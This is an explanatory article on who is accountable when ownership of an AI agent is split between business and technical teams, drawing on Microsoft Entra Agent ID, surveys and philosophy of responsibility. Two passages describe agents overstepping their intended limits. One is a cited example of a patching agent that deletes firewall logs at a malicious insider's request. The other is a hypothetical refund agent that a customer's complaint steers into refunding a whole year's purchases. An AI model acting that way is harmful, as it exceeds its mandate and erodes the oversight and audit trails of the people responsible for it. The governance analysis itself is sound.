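# Responsibility gaps when ownership of an AI agent is divided between functions

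## What does it mean to divide ownership of an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools and other systems. Where a chatbot would answer a question about a refund, an agent looks up the order, works out whether the customer qualifies and sends the money. Companies that deploy agents often divide accountability for them. One function, such as customer service, is accountable for the agent's purpose, and another, often a platform or IT team, is accountable for its permissions and its connections to data and tools. This split may leave no one to hold responsible when the agent causes harm, even though it looks like an ordinary division of labour.

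### What an agent consists of

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes, but the parts are fairly standard. A language model does the reasoning. Written instructions set its role and limits, and tools let it act on other systems, for example by writing to a database or making a payment. An agent also has access controls, logs, guardrails (automatic checks that block or flag certain behaviour), and points where a human must give approval.

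An ordinary program can have all the same connections, but its programmers wrote down the steps beforehand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which a company can adjust. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely humans are involved. A coding agent that can browse the web and change files, but needs approval at every step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

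An agent's permissions can extend well beyond its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, gives an example. A company sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. Someone would need to know both the agent's permissions and its purpose to see that it could delete the logs and that doing so was not part of its job.

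### Why one department rarely knows enough

The people who do the work now hold much of the knowledge an agent needs. In *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) draw on their own deployments, including a set of agents for small tourism firms. They describe business processes as full of informal rules, exceptions and judgment calls that are rarely written down. Engineers typically have no direct access to this knowledge, so they can build an agent that handles the ideal case but fails on real ones. The usual routine, in which the business writes requirements and engineering implements them, does not help. An agent built that way can work technically and still not fit how the department operates.

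The people who know the work tend to lack technical experience. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) looks at consumer insights teams, who study what customers want, and the data science teams they work alongside. The insights staff understand the application but have never overseen a deployed tool and its maintenance, while the data scientists often own the infrastructure. Some decisions belong to both teams. Wording a prompt or setting a guardrail, such as a limit on refunds, takes technical skill, but only someone who knows the work can tell whether the choice was a good one.

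Michael McCullough, president of Improving, a firm that builds agents, told a meeting of Canadian technology executives that the people who understand the business and the people who understand agents are often on different teams, and that each side tends to wait for the other to bridge the gap, according to *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* The two sides can also differ over who is accountable. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), technical staff stressed system-level risks and vulnerabilities, whereas people in jobs such as marketing operations placed accountability with outside providers or the compliance department.

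This evidence is soft. It comes from interviews and practitioners' experience, including that of some people who sell agent-building services, and there is no count of how many companies have the problem. Still, the accounts agree, and they explain why a company might want two owners. A single owner from either department would answer for things he or she does not understand. A single owner higher up would have a different problem. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?* guesses that the job falls in practice to the chief information officer, who then answers for work in departments he or she does not run.

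### The purpose owner and the integration owner

In this report, an "owner" is the person or function accountable for some aspect of an AI agent, not the holder of property rights in it. The purpose owner is accountable for what the agent is for, what it may do and whether it should keep running. The integration owner is accountable for its connections, credentials, permissions, configuration and technical operation. A dual-owner scheme is any arrangement that assigns these two roles for one agent to different people or functions.

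Both labels are this reference's own, since companies name the split differently (Microsoft, for example, has sponsors and owners). The closest match is in *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a template from the International Foundation for Information Technology (IF4IT) for keeping a register of agents. It has fields for a "Business Owner", who is accountable for the agent's purpose, value and business outcomes and decides whether it stays in operation, and a "Technical Owner", who is accountable for configuration, operation and maintenance.

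For an agent that handles money and customer data, the decisions would normally fall roughly as follows.

| Matter | The purpose owner decides | The integration owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | which tasks the agent takes on, and which it must leave to people | which tools it can call |
| Money | how much it may pay out, and to whom | how the payment connection enforces the limit |
| Data | what information the task calls for | which databases it can reach, and with which credentials |
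| Failure | which errors the business can tolerate | timeouts, retries, alerts and rollback |
| Change | whether the agent may serve a new use | when a new model version or connection goes live |
| Ending | whether it should keep running | how to disconnect it and revoke its access |

In practice, companies divide these responsibilities somewhat differently. In a case that IMDA describes, a "use case owner" at PwC Singapore is responsible for whether a report-drafting application is appropriate and has proper human oversight. An internal unit called the AI Factory designs the prompts, configures the tools and builds the guardrails, and a separate risk team advises on access rights. The technical side therefore words the instructions, though this might seem like a business matter. However a company divides the responsibilities, each row of the table covers a single matter that two people settle,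 one in words and the other in settings, but no row covers whether the words and the settings agree.

### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsibility" covers several relations, and a person can stand in one without standing in the others. Suppose a county engineer must check the bolts on a bridge every spring. She has forward-looking responsibility, a duty to see that something does or does not happen. One year she skips the check, a bolt shears and a car goes through the railing. She then has backward-looking responsibility, meaning it is fitting to blame her for what happened, or to demand that she explain or repair it.

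Accountability is an actor's obligation to explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Mark Bovens's widely used definition, which *No One to Blame* (2026) adopts for AI, has these same elements. An engineer who did every check is still accountable because she has to take her records to the inquiry, even though it may well clear her.

Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The county may owe the driver money even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy.

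*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, divides responsibility more finely, into five senses. Responsibility as a virtue and as an obligation are forward-looking, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking.

An ownership title creates forward-looking responsibility. This resembles what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called role responsibility, which *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* explains as taking responsibility for a specific set of tasks. Blame afterwards requires more, including, on most theories, wrongdoing. *The Food Warden*, a study of how people distribute responsibilities in synthetic biology, draws on the political philosopher Robert Goodin to distinguish an obligation to perform a defined action, such as checking a bridge's bolts every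 spring, from an obligation to bring about an outcome, such as keeping the bridge safe. The distinction matters a good deal for owners of agents. If an engineer checks the bolts every spring and the bridge still falls down, whether she did anything wrong depends on which obligation she had taken on.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent's acts can have legal consequences for whoever it acts for, even if the agent is not a legal person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists agency law, product liability, vicarious liability (where one party answers for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's) and contract as possible routes to liability, though some points are still unsettled. A customer who has lost money may care only that one of these routes leads to a company that can pay. But holding the company liable does not settle which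 of two departments inside it should have acted differently.

A responsibility gap arises when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, yet nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Andreas Matthias introduced the idea for learning machines whose behaviour no human could predict. The problem of many hands, an old complaint about large organisations, is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) observes that when many people contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes "difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the results". This problem may arise even in a dual-owner scheme, which has only two main parties.

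### The refund agent: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's customer service department, the purpose owner, wants an agent to handle refunds. It lets the agent pay up to $200 without review, by which it means $200 per customer. The platform team, the integration owner, connects the agent to the payment system and enforces a limit of $200 per transaction. It also turns on automatic retries, which resend any payment request that gets no answer.

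Over one weekend the payment system develops a fault. It makes each payment and then times out before confirming it. There are 900 customers waiting for a refund of $80 each. The first request pays a customer $80 and gets no answer, so the software sends it again, and then once more. Every one of the 900 receives three payments where one was due. The excess is

900 customers × 2 extra payments × $80 = $144,000.

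No payment breaks the limit as built, because $80 is well under $200. Each customer's total of $240 breaks the limit as meant.

A per-customer limit would have halved the loss. It would have allowed the second payment, which brings a customer's total to $160, and blocked the third, which would bring it to $240, provided that the software counts payments made and not just payments confirmed. The company would then have lost one extra payment per customer, or 900 × $80 = $72,000. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the general point that what a step means for governance depends on the steps before it. An $80 refund is fine on its own, but a third in a row to the same person for the same order is a mistake that a check can't catch if it looks at transactions one at a time.

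Someone who works with payments will object that the real mistake was the retries. A timeout means that no answer came back, but the money may still have moved. Payment companies' standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that identifies a repeated request. Adyen, a payment company, explains in its documentation that a merchant can safely resend a request with the same key after a timeout. The *Idempotency Key* page from Primer, another payments firm, describes the key as an optional feature that prevents multiple charges or refunds.

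The objection is a good one, since keys would have reduced the excess to zero, and the platform team arguably slipped. But keys would not have fixed the limit. A customer who returned three separate $80 items that weekend would have received three genuine refunds, each with its own key. The refunds would have totaled $240 without review, because no single payment breaks the limit as built. This mismatch existed from the first day, before the retries made it expensive.

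In this story, the AI model approves refunds that customers were owed, so the unpredictability that worried Matthias plays no part. The cause is also easy to trace, since anyone with the payment records and the configuration could reconstruct the weekend in an afternoon. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn of a different case, in which payment approvals pass through a chain of agents and fragmented logs make it hard to determine which component or design choice caused an error. The problem here is closer to one that the trade publication SiliconANGLE describes, in which an agent stays entirely within its permissions and still fails to do what the business intended.

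On Monday morning customer service can point out that it chose a sensible limit and had no part in configuring retries. The platform team can reply that it received a limit of $200, enforced it, and heard nothing about customers. If each job was a list of tasks, both teams finished theirs. If one team was also responsible for keeping refunds within what the company intended, that team failed, but it isn't clear from their titles which team that was. Customer service is responsible for what the agent may do, and the platform team for the agent's permissions and configuration. Making the permissions and configuration match what the agent may do could be part of either job or neither, so it is unclear who is responsible for the mismatch.

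## How do companies divide ownership of agents today?

The best-documented dual-owner scheme is part of Microsoft Entra, a service that companies use to control which people and programs can sign in to their systems. A component called Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own accounts and assigns people to each account in defined roles. Each role carries particular rights in the software, so one can compare what people are responsible for with what they can do, which is hard with job titles.

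### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft describes Agent ID as a model that "separates technical administration from business accountability". The purpose owner, whom Microsoft calls the "sponsor", is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Sponsors are usually product managers, team leads or others who understand what the agent is for. The integration owner is typically a developer or IT professional who sets up the agent and manages its configuration and credentials. Microsoft calls this person the "owner", though "technical owner" is less confusing.

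Both roles exist at two levels, the agent identity and the blueprint. An agent identity is a single agent's account. A blueprint is the template from which a company creates such accounts, and many agents can share one. For a single agent, the rights are as follows.

| | Sponsor | Technical owner |
|---|---|---|
| Must every agent have one? | Yes, at least one | No |
| Who can hold the role? | People, including guests, and certain groups | People, including guests, and software accounts |
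| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Turn it back on | No | Yes |
| Delete it reversibly | Yes | Yes |
| Restore it, or delete it for good | No | Yes |
| Change its credentials | No | Yes, on the blueprint |
| Change its other settings | No | Yes |
| Appoint sponsors | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint technical owners | No | Yes |

Administrators with company-wide roles can manage any agent. An optional "manager" can request access for an agent's user account but cannot change or delete the agent.

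Until September 4, 2026, Microsoft's page on these roles contradicted itself about whether a sponsor could re-enable an agent. One passage listed "enabling and disabling" among the sponsor's rights, while another said that owners could re-enable an agent "unlike sponsors". EntraDiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* that Microsoft deleted "enabling" that day and added a statement that sponsors can't re-enable or restore agents. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask a technical owner or an administrator for help. Microsoft added a similar note to its instructions for users the same day (EntraDiff, *Manage Agent Identities End User*, 2026). The edits may only describe how the software already worked.

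Not letting sponsors restart agents makes sense for security. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, the sponsor judges during an incident whether the agent's behaviour is expected, and can suspend the agent. If an attacker has taken control, Microsoft advises changing the agent's credentials before anyone turns it back on, and a sponsor can't change them. A sponsor who restarted the agent alone might let the attacker control it again. But the restriction also stops the person who best knows whether the business needs the agent from restarting it after a false alarm.

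### What Microsoft's rules leave open

A company can run an agent that has a sponsor but no technical owner. The sponsor can switch the agent off, but only an administrator can change its settings. Administrators aren't an obvious choice to take on the missing owner's responsibility, because Microsoft deliberately doesn't make them sponsors by default, to avoid burdening them with "direct responsibility for individual agents". Missing owners also complicate a policy that Microsoft is previewing for idle agents. According to EntraDiff's running log, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the software notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Administrators can name fallback recipients for the notices, and will need to do so for any agent without a technical owner.

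It is also unclear how much a sponsor answers for. In its overview of the platform, Microsoft recommends that each agent have "a designated party accountable" for its actions, permissions and overall security. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the system uses the list of sponsors to identify who is responsible for an agent. Sponsors can request an access package (a bundle of permissions) on the agent's behalf, and they must justify the request. But they can't change the agent's configuration or credentials, so the person named as responsible answers for security settings that he or she isn't authorized to change.

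Some settings fall outside both roles. Entra manages accounts and access, but payment limits and retry rules, like those of the refund agent, are set in other software. Whoever configures that software may not be the technical owner listed in Entra.

Microsoft allows one agent up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. Every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights, so well over 100 people could each be able to disable the agent or change its sponsors. Having several sponsors helps cover holidays and resignations, and the limit doesn't show how many a typical company appoints. Still, an investigator trying to find out who was accountable for an agent's purpose could end up with a hundred names, and Microsoft's description of the role does not rank one sponsor above another. Microsoft's preview policies let a company require a minimum number of sponsors and periodic reconfirmation,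 which would help more when a sponsor is absent than when there are too many.

The technical owner can be a piece of software. Microsoft allows a service principal, the account that a program uses to sign in, to own an agent, so that a management service can modify or delete agents without a person's involvement. This is convenient for a company with thousands of agents, but nobody can blame a program or demand an explanation from it. To find a person on the technical side, an investigator would have to look up who runs the program, and that person may never have heard of the agent. IMDA also recommends that companies tie every agent's identity to someone or something for accountability, such as a supervising agent, a human user or a department.

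People can also acquire these roles without being chosen for them. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee becomes the sponsor. When a program creates an agent with no user involved, the program has to name a sponsor. Anyone who creates a blueprint in the role of Agent ID Developer also becomes its technical owner. These rules appear to allow one developer to become both sponsor and technical owner of the same blueprint. Microsoft notes that creators often sponsor unpublished agents and that the sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them, a handover that depends on someone remembering to make it.

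Blueprints complicate the technical side further. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports tests in which a security analyst could set credentials only on the blueprint, not on an individual agent. An agent's technical owner may therefore depend on the blueprint's owner to change its credentials. Under one of Microsoft's settings, agents also inherit every permission of a certain type that their blueprint holds, including any added later. Suppose a company has made a refund agent and a complaints agent from one blueprint. If the blueprint's owner adds a permission because the complaints agent needs it, the refund agent gets it too, even though its sponsor never asked for it.

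Finally, Microsoft states that when a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* presents this as a guarantee that some human is always accountable. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that unless the company has set up notifications, the transfer is silent and "no human actively knows they are now responsible", which Microsoft calls "orphaned accountability". Elsewhere Microsoft lists the transfer as a task that an administrator can add to a workflow, so it may not always be automatic. Even if it always works, a manager could learn of the duty only after the agent had done some harm. It would be odd to blame the manager for neglecting a duty that nobody had mentioned, even though the register would be complete.

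### Schemes with more owners, or fewer

PwC Singapore has an application that uses three agents to draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. Four parties are responsible for it: the use case owner, the risk team, the AI Factory (the internal unit that builds the application) and the people who use the drafts. According to IMDA, after launch the AI Factory monitors changes in the underlying models and manages updates so that users don't have to. Users must check the drafts for accuracy and completeness and approve them before anyone relies on them.

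These reviewers provide a protection that the refund agent lacked. If the AI Factory words a prompt badly, a professional who knows the subject may catch the resulting bad draft before it does damage. The arrangement also makes it fairly clear whom to ask first about an error in a finished report. It is less clear who decides what the agents can access. The risk team only advises on access rights, and the AI Factory connects the application to "approved knowledge bases", but IMDA does not say who approves them.

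IMDA's own illustration of how a company might allocate responsibilities cuts the work differently, into four groups:

- Leaders, such as board members and department heads, define what the company may use agents for and set limits on the data that agents can reach.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents.
- Cybersecurity teams define baseline guardrails and probe the agents for weaknesses.
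- Users are responsible for proper use, for attending training and for reporting problems.

The product team here includes product managers and software engineers. For the refund agent, one team would have both decided what the $200 limit meant and written the code that enforced it, so the mismatch would have been that team's failure. But deciding a rule and configuring it are still separated elsewhere. Leaders decide what data an agent may use, and engineers under someone else's management must turn that decision into permissions. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when several parties handle different parts of an agent's lifecycle, and it recommends defining each party's responsibilities clearly.

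Tencent, the Chinese technology company, leaves much of the decision about permissions to the users of its coding agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, the agent can by default read files freely, but it needs a person's approval to edit them, run commands or reach the network. Approval to edit lasts only for that session. Each user or organisation can set stricter or looser defaults for a given project, so a harmless prototype need not have the same rules as a system with customer data. A developer who works this way chooses both the task and the permissions, and so has little room to blame another department if the two don't match. Tencent keeps some control, since CodeBuddy can require new approval for a suspicious command that resembles one the user has already allowed. If something goes wrong, a dispute is more likely to be between Tencent, which wrote the defaults, and the user who relaxed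 them.

The consulting firm McKinsey expects the number of owners to depend on how much an agent does by itself. Its *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* distinguishes two lines of accountability. End-user accountability lies with the person or team that deploys an agent in its own work and owns the output. Platform accountability lies with those who create, train, tune or orchestrate the agent. In McKinsey's example of an online retailer that uses agents for email campaigns, marketing managers set the objectives and approve the content, while a marketing operations specialist adjusts the agents. Both jobs are in marketing, so the division is narrower than one between a business department and IT. McKinsey adds a possible third line for someone in central IT who oversees the building of agents or selects them from vendors.

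McKinsey expects the two main lines to stay separate where people lead the work and the agent assists, but says they are "likely to be combined" once the agent leads, even if people check critical decisions. The article gives no evidence or explanation for this forecast. One possible reason is that end-user accountability makes most sense when a user sees each output before it goes anywhere. If nobody does, whoever tunes the agent has most of the influence over it. But making the agent more autonomous does not give either department the other's knowledge, so the usual reason for having two owners is as strong as before. Microsoft, by contrast, requires a sponsor for every agent identity, however autonomous the agent is.

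*The Chief AI Officer* (Dayaratna, 2026), a paper from the research firm IDC, argues that companies need one executive accountable for AI strategy, outcomes, risk and scale. Microsoft sponsored the paper, although its own product divides accountability for each agent. The two approaches are compatible, since one executive can oversee many pairs of owners. But an executive responsible for several thousand agents is unlikely to notice that one agent's limit applies per transaction when it should apply per customer.

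### How often is ownership unclear?

Most of the available figures come from vendor-funded surveys. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes computer security, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% of organisations assign responsibility to security or IT when an agent does something unintended, 25% to development or engineering, and 18% to business or product owners, while 15% are unsure. These figures fall well short of supporting the article's headline claim that "nobody knows" who owns agents' access at most companies. Business owners, who were not surveyed, might also have described their own responsibility differently.

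The same survey covered control of agents' identities and access. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that security leads this work at 28% of organisations, development or engineering at 21%, IT at 19% and specialist identity teams at 9%. The Alliance concludes that responsibility is fragmented, which may be true, but these percentages don't show it. They would look the same if every company had one clear owner and some chose security while others chose IT. The published figures also don't show how many companies use dual-owner schemes, in which one owner is responsible for an agent's purpose and another for its connections.

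The survey found that some agents use shared accounts at 43% of organisations, so a log may not identify any one person. At 31%, agents can operate under a human user's identity, and the log may point to an employee who had nothing to do with the action. About 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did, which would hamper an inquiry under any of the schemes above.

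In an earlier survey, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" across all environments. The survey questioned 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, financed it and helped write the questions. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes the 28% as able to trace actions to a "human sponsor". But the original wording includes organisations that can trace an action only as far as another program, so the share that can trace actions to a person may be lower. Another 46% can trace actions in some environments, and 43% had come across gaps in ownership and accountability, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*.

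A company also has to know that an agent exists before it can assign anyone to it. In a third survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), conducted in January 2026 with 418 respondents, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and had an interest in a high figure. Even if the true figure were half of 82%, it would be a problem for any scheme that relies on a register of agents.

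A larger poll by the professional association ISACA asked more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy about AI systems in general. 28% said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, 13% named the chief information security officer, and 20% did not know. ISACA (2026) also reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI governance, but no single product depends on the result.

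Senior technology executives report a different problem. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers surveyed by IBM (2026) said they are held accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. The survey covered 2,000 executives between January and April 2026, and 70% said business teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, according to MarketScale's *IBM study finds only 11% of tech executives ready for AI agent* (2026). IBM sells AI systems and consulting to such companies, and the executives had a motive to stress how little they control. Still, their complaint fits the guess that agents without a clear owner end up with the chief information officer.

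One survey suggests that many IT departments can name an owner for every AI agent but can't say what that owner is responsible for. Ivanti, a vendor of IT management software, surveyed 3,900 employees in six countries. The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use, yet 85% say each agent has* reports that 85% of the IT professionals surveyed said every agent had a named owner, but only 42% said that ownership was clear. This is a secondhand account of a vendor's research, and the size of the difference may depend on how Ivanti worded the two questions.

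## When does a harm caused through an agent leave a responsibility gap?

An entry in a register does not make anyone blameworthy. Philosophers broadly agree on the conditions for blame, though they argue about the details. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give three conditions for blaming someone who failed to meet an obligation. The person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have performed the action or caused its result. And they must have known, or should have known, that the action was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences.

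For an agent with two owners, it helps to arrange these conditions slightly differently, as contribution, control, knowledge and wrongdoing. Someone can contribute to a harm without being able to control it, as when a driver's brakes fail without warning and he cannot prevent a crash. Wrongdoing means failing to meet an obligation, and it needs to be checked separately here because the two owners' obligations may be unclear.

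Someone who seems to meet every condition may still have a defence. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a person who promises to help a friend move but breaks the promise because his own mother needs urgent care. He has a justification, since the more important obligation overrides the promise. Coercion is an excuse, and so is ignorance that isn't the person's own fault. A young child is exempt from blame altogether.

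### Testing the two owners of the refund agent

In the refund story, 900 customers each received $80 three times, and the company lost $144,000. Here the conditions apply to the two owners as individuals, the head of customer service and the head of the platform team. Whether the company itself can be to blame is a separate question. As the story stands, there is a case for blaming the platform head, because the platform team controlled the retries and people who run payment software should know to use idempotency keys. If it is fair to blame the platform head for the duplicate payments, there may be no gap.

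This easy answer no longer works if the platform team did use idempotency keys but a fault at the payment company made its system ignore them. The same payments go out, and now only the limit could have stopped any of them. A per-customer limit would still have halved the loss, saving $72,000. The two owners can fairly blame the payment company for the other half, but who is to blame for the $72,000?

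| Condition | Head of customer service | Head of the platform team | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Yes, by asking for "$200" without adding "per customer" | Yes, by applying the limit to each transaction | Yes |
| Control | Yes, could have said what the limit applied to | Yes, could have asked | Yes |
| Knowledge | Knew what the limit meant, but not how the software applied it | Knew how the software applied it, but not what it meant | Had every fact needed to see the mismatch |
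| Wrongdoing | Only if the job included saying so | Only if the job included asking | Only if one of them had a duty to compare the two |

Together, the two meet the knowledge condition, but neither meets it alone. A five-minute conversation on Friday afternoon would have revealed the problem, but neither knew there was anything to discuss.

Control can split in the same way. For example, the platform team might be able to enforce a per-customer limit only by matching payments to customer records that only customer service can release. Neither owner could then fix the limit alone, but each could ask the other for help, so the split excuses them less than it first seems to.

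The condition also covers what people should have known, so ignorance doesn't settle whether there is a gap either. If the head of customer service had a duty to say what the limit applied to, and the platform head had a duty to ask, both are somewhat to blame and there is no gap. But the head of customer service assumed that engineers who build payment limits would ask about an ambiguous instruction, and the platform head assumed that a manager who wanted the limit to cover several payments would say so. Both assumptions can be reasonable if nobody ever told either of them whose job it was to clarify the limit. Each owner's excuse rests on a duty that the other supposedly had. Neither may have had it, in which case there can be a gap even though both were fairly conscientious.

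### Unpredictable machines

The original argument about responsibility gaps and AI, made by Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, located the problem in the machine, not in how departments divide ownership. Matthias began with how people assign responsibility for ordinary devices. The manufacturer specifies how a device behaves, often in a manual, and this gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible for the fire, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, society bears the loss and doesn't blame the technician.

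Matthias argued that learning machines would make such blameless cases common. In one of his examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. On Matthias's account, a responsibility gap arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

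He described this loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. In a neural network, the learned information sits in numerical weights that people can't read directly, so they have to probe the network with tests. A system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, may keep learning while in use, and some errors are then a necessary part of its operation. Finally, an agent acts out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear about a fault only much later.

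Even if nobody could have predicted a particular error, people may be able to predict such systems statistically. A company that deploys a system with a known error rate takes a known risk, and it makes sense to ask whether that risk was reasonable. Matthias dismissed statistical prediction in a footnote, on the ground that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, but this dismissal seems too quick.

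His argument fits today's AI agents fairly well, although the weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed while it works. Its owners still can't read its next action from the weights, and what it does depends on the messages and documents it comes across. Suppose a customer sends the refund agent a long complaint about a broken kettle. The agent, which passed every test, refunds everything the customer bought that year, in payments of less than $200 each. A conversation on Friday afternoon would not have helped, because neither owner had any of the missing knowledge.

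A useful test is whether the owners could have foreseen the harm by pooling what they knew. If they could, the problem came from the division of work; otherwise, it came from the model. Splitting the ownership of an agent can cause or fix the first kind of problem, but it does not make the model more predictable. The owners can still cap the damage. A correctly set limit of $200 per customer would have stopped the kettle refunds at that amount, whatever happened inside the model.

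### Many hands

Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He rejected the ideas that whoever is at the top should always take the blame and that everyone in the organisation should share it. He wanted to judge each official individually, by asking whether that person had made a difference to the outcome and had acted without ignorance or compulsion. His approach suits the refund agent, but the difficulty is that both owners plead ignorance.

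In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, naming many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. An investigator at the retailer could find all four. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that assigning responsibility after a failure gets harder as the system becomes more complex.

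The definition that best fits two owners comes from the 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart. They say a problem of many hands occurs when a collective is responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members is. Two people are enough if they meet the conditions for responsibility together but each lacks one alone. Having only two owners makes it easier to find the people to question, but the problem remains if the knowledge is split between them.

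*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that bureaucracies and corporations could produce gaps in blame long before learning machines existed, and that AI creates new versions of the problem, often by adding more parties. Its example is an automated car, which involves a driver, a manufacturer, at least one software company, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several public agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

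*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) applies this thinking to AI agents, looking at where a learned model is combined with rules that people wrote. It describes a fraud detection system that sends a transaction for review if its score is 0.75 or higher. A transaction that scores 0.72 goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. The model's score may have been too low, or the threshold may have been too high for that type of transaction. Data scientists own the model's performance and others configure the rules, so each side can blame the other. The refund agent's limit raises the same difficulty, even though no learned model contributed to the mistake.

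Solozobov also compares how completely companies could fill in a six-part record of each automated decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. For a system of fixed rules, five of the six parts follow from the design. For AI agents, none does, because decisions, evidence and responsibility are scattered among several agents and outside services. These results come from one independent researcher's analysis of system designs, not from measurements in working companies. They also concern incomplete records, whereas in the refund case the records are good and the duties are unclear. Someone may be responsible even when the records don't show who. For similar reasons, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) recommends splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" (epistemic means "to do with knowledge") and "control misalignments".

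Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an agent may run on open-source code from developers all over the world, which makes it hard to trace liability to any one of them. They also imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They propose a remedy from maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. A court could similarly take an agent's funds. A retailer whose agent has two named owners doesn't need this remedy. But those owners didn't write the agent's open-source parts, and naming them as owners does not make them blameworthy for a flaw in those parts that they had no way to detect.

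### Which gaps can two named owners fill?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap treat at least four problems as one. These problems have different causes, and naming two owners would help with some much more than others.

A culpability gap exists when nobody is blameworthy for a harmful outcome because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A title such as "technical owner" doesn't give its holder missing knowledge or, by itself, remove the excuse of ignorance. A written duty can remove that excuse: if the integration owner's job description says to confirm what every limit applies to, the platform head can no longer plead ignorance about the $200.

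A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain to one another what they did and why, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. Having two owners helps here because customer service can explain what the limit was for and the platform team can explain how the software applied it, though someone still has to put the two explanations together. For the kettle refunds, however, both owners may lack an explanation.

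Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a public forum, so this gap doesn't arise for a retailer. It could arise for a welfare office that used an agent to decide claims. Officials who dealt with claimants in person once had a good deal of discretion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how software has moved much of it to the IT experts who translate the law into code and who often work for private contractors. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the benefit systems of some US states. A purpose owner inside the welfare office would give citizens an official to question, but that official could pass on only what the contractor had disclosed.

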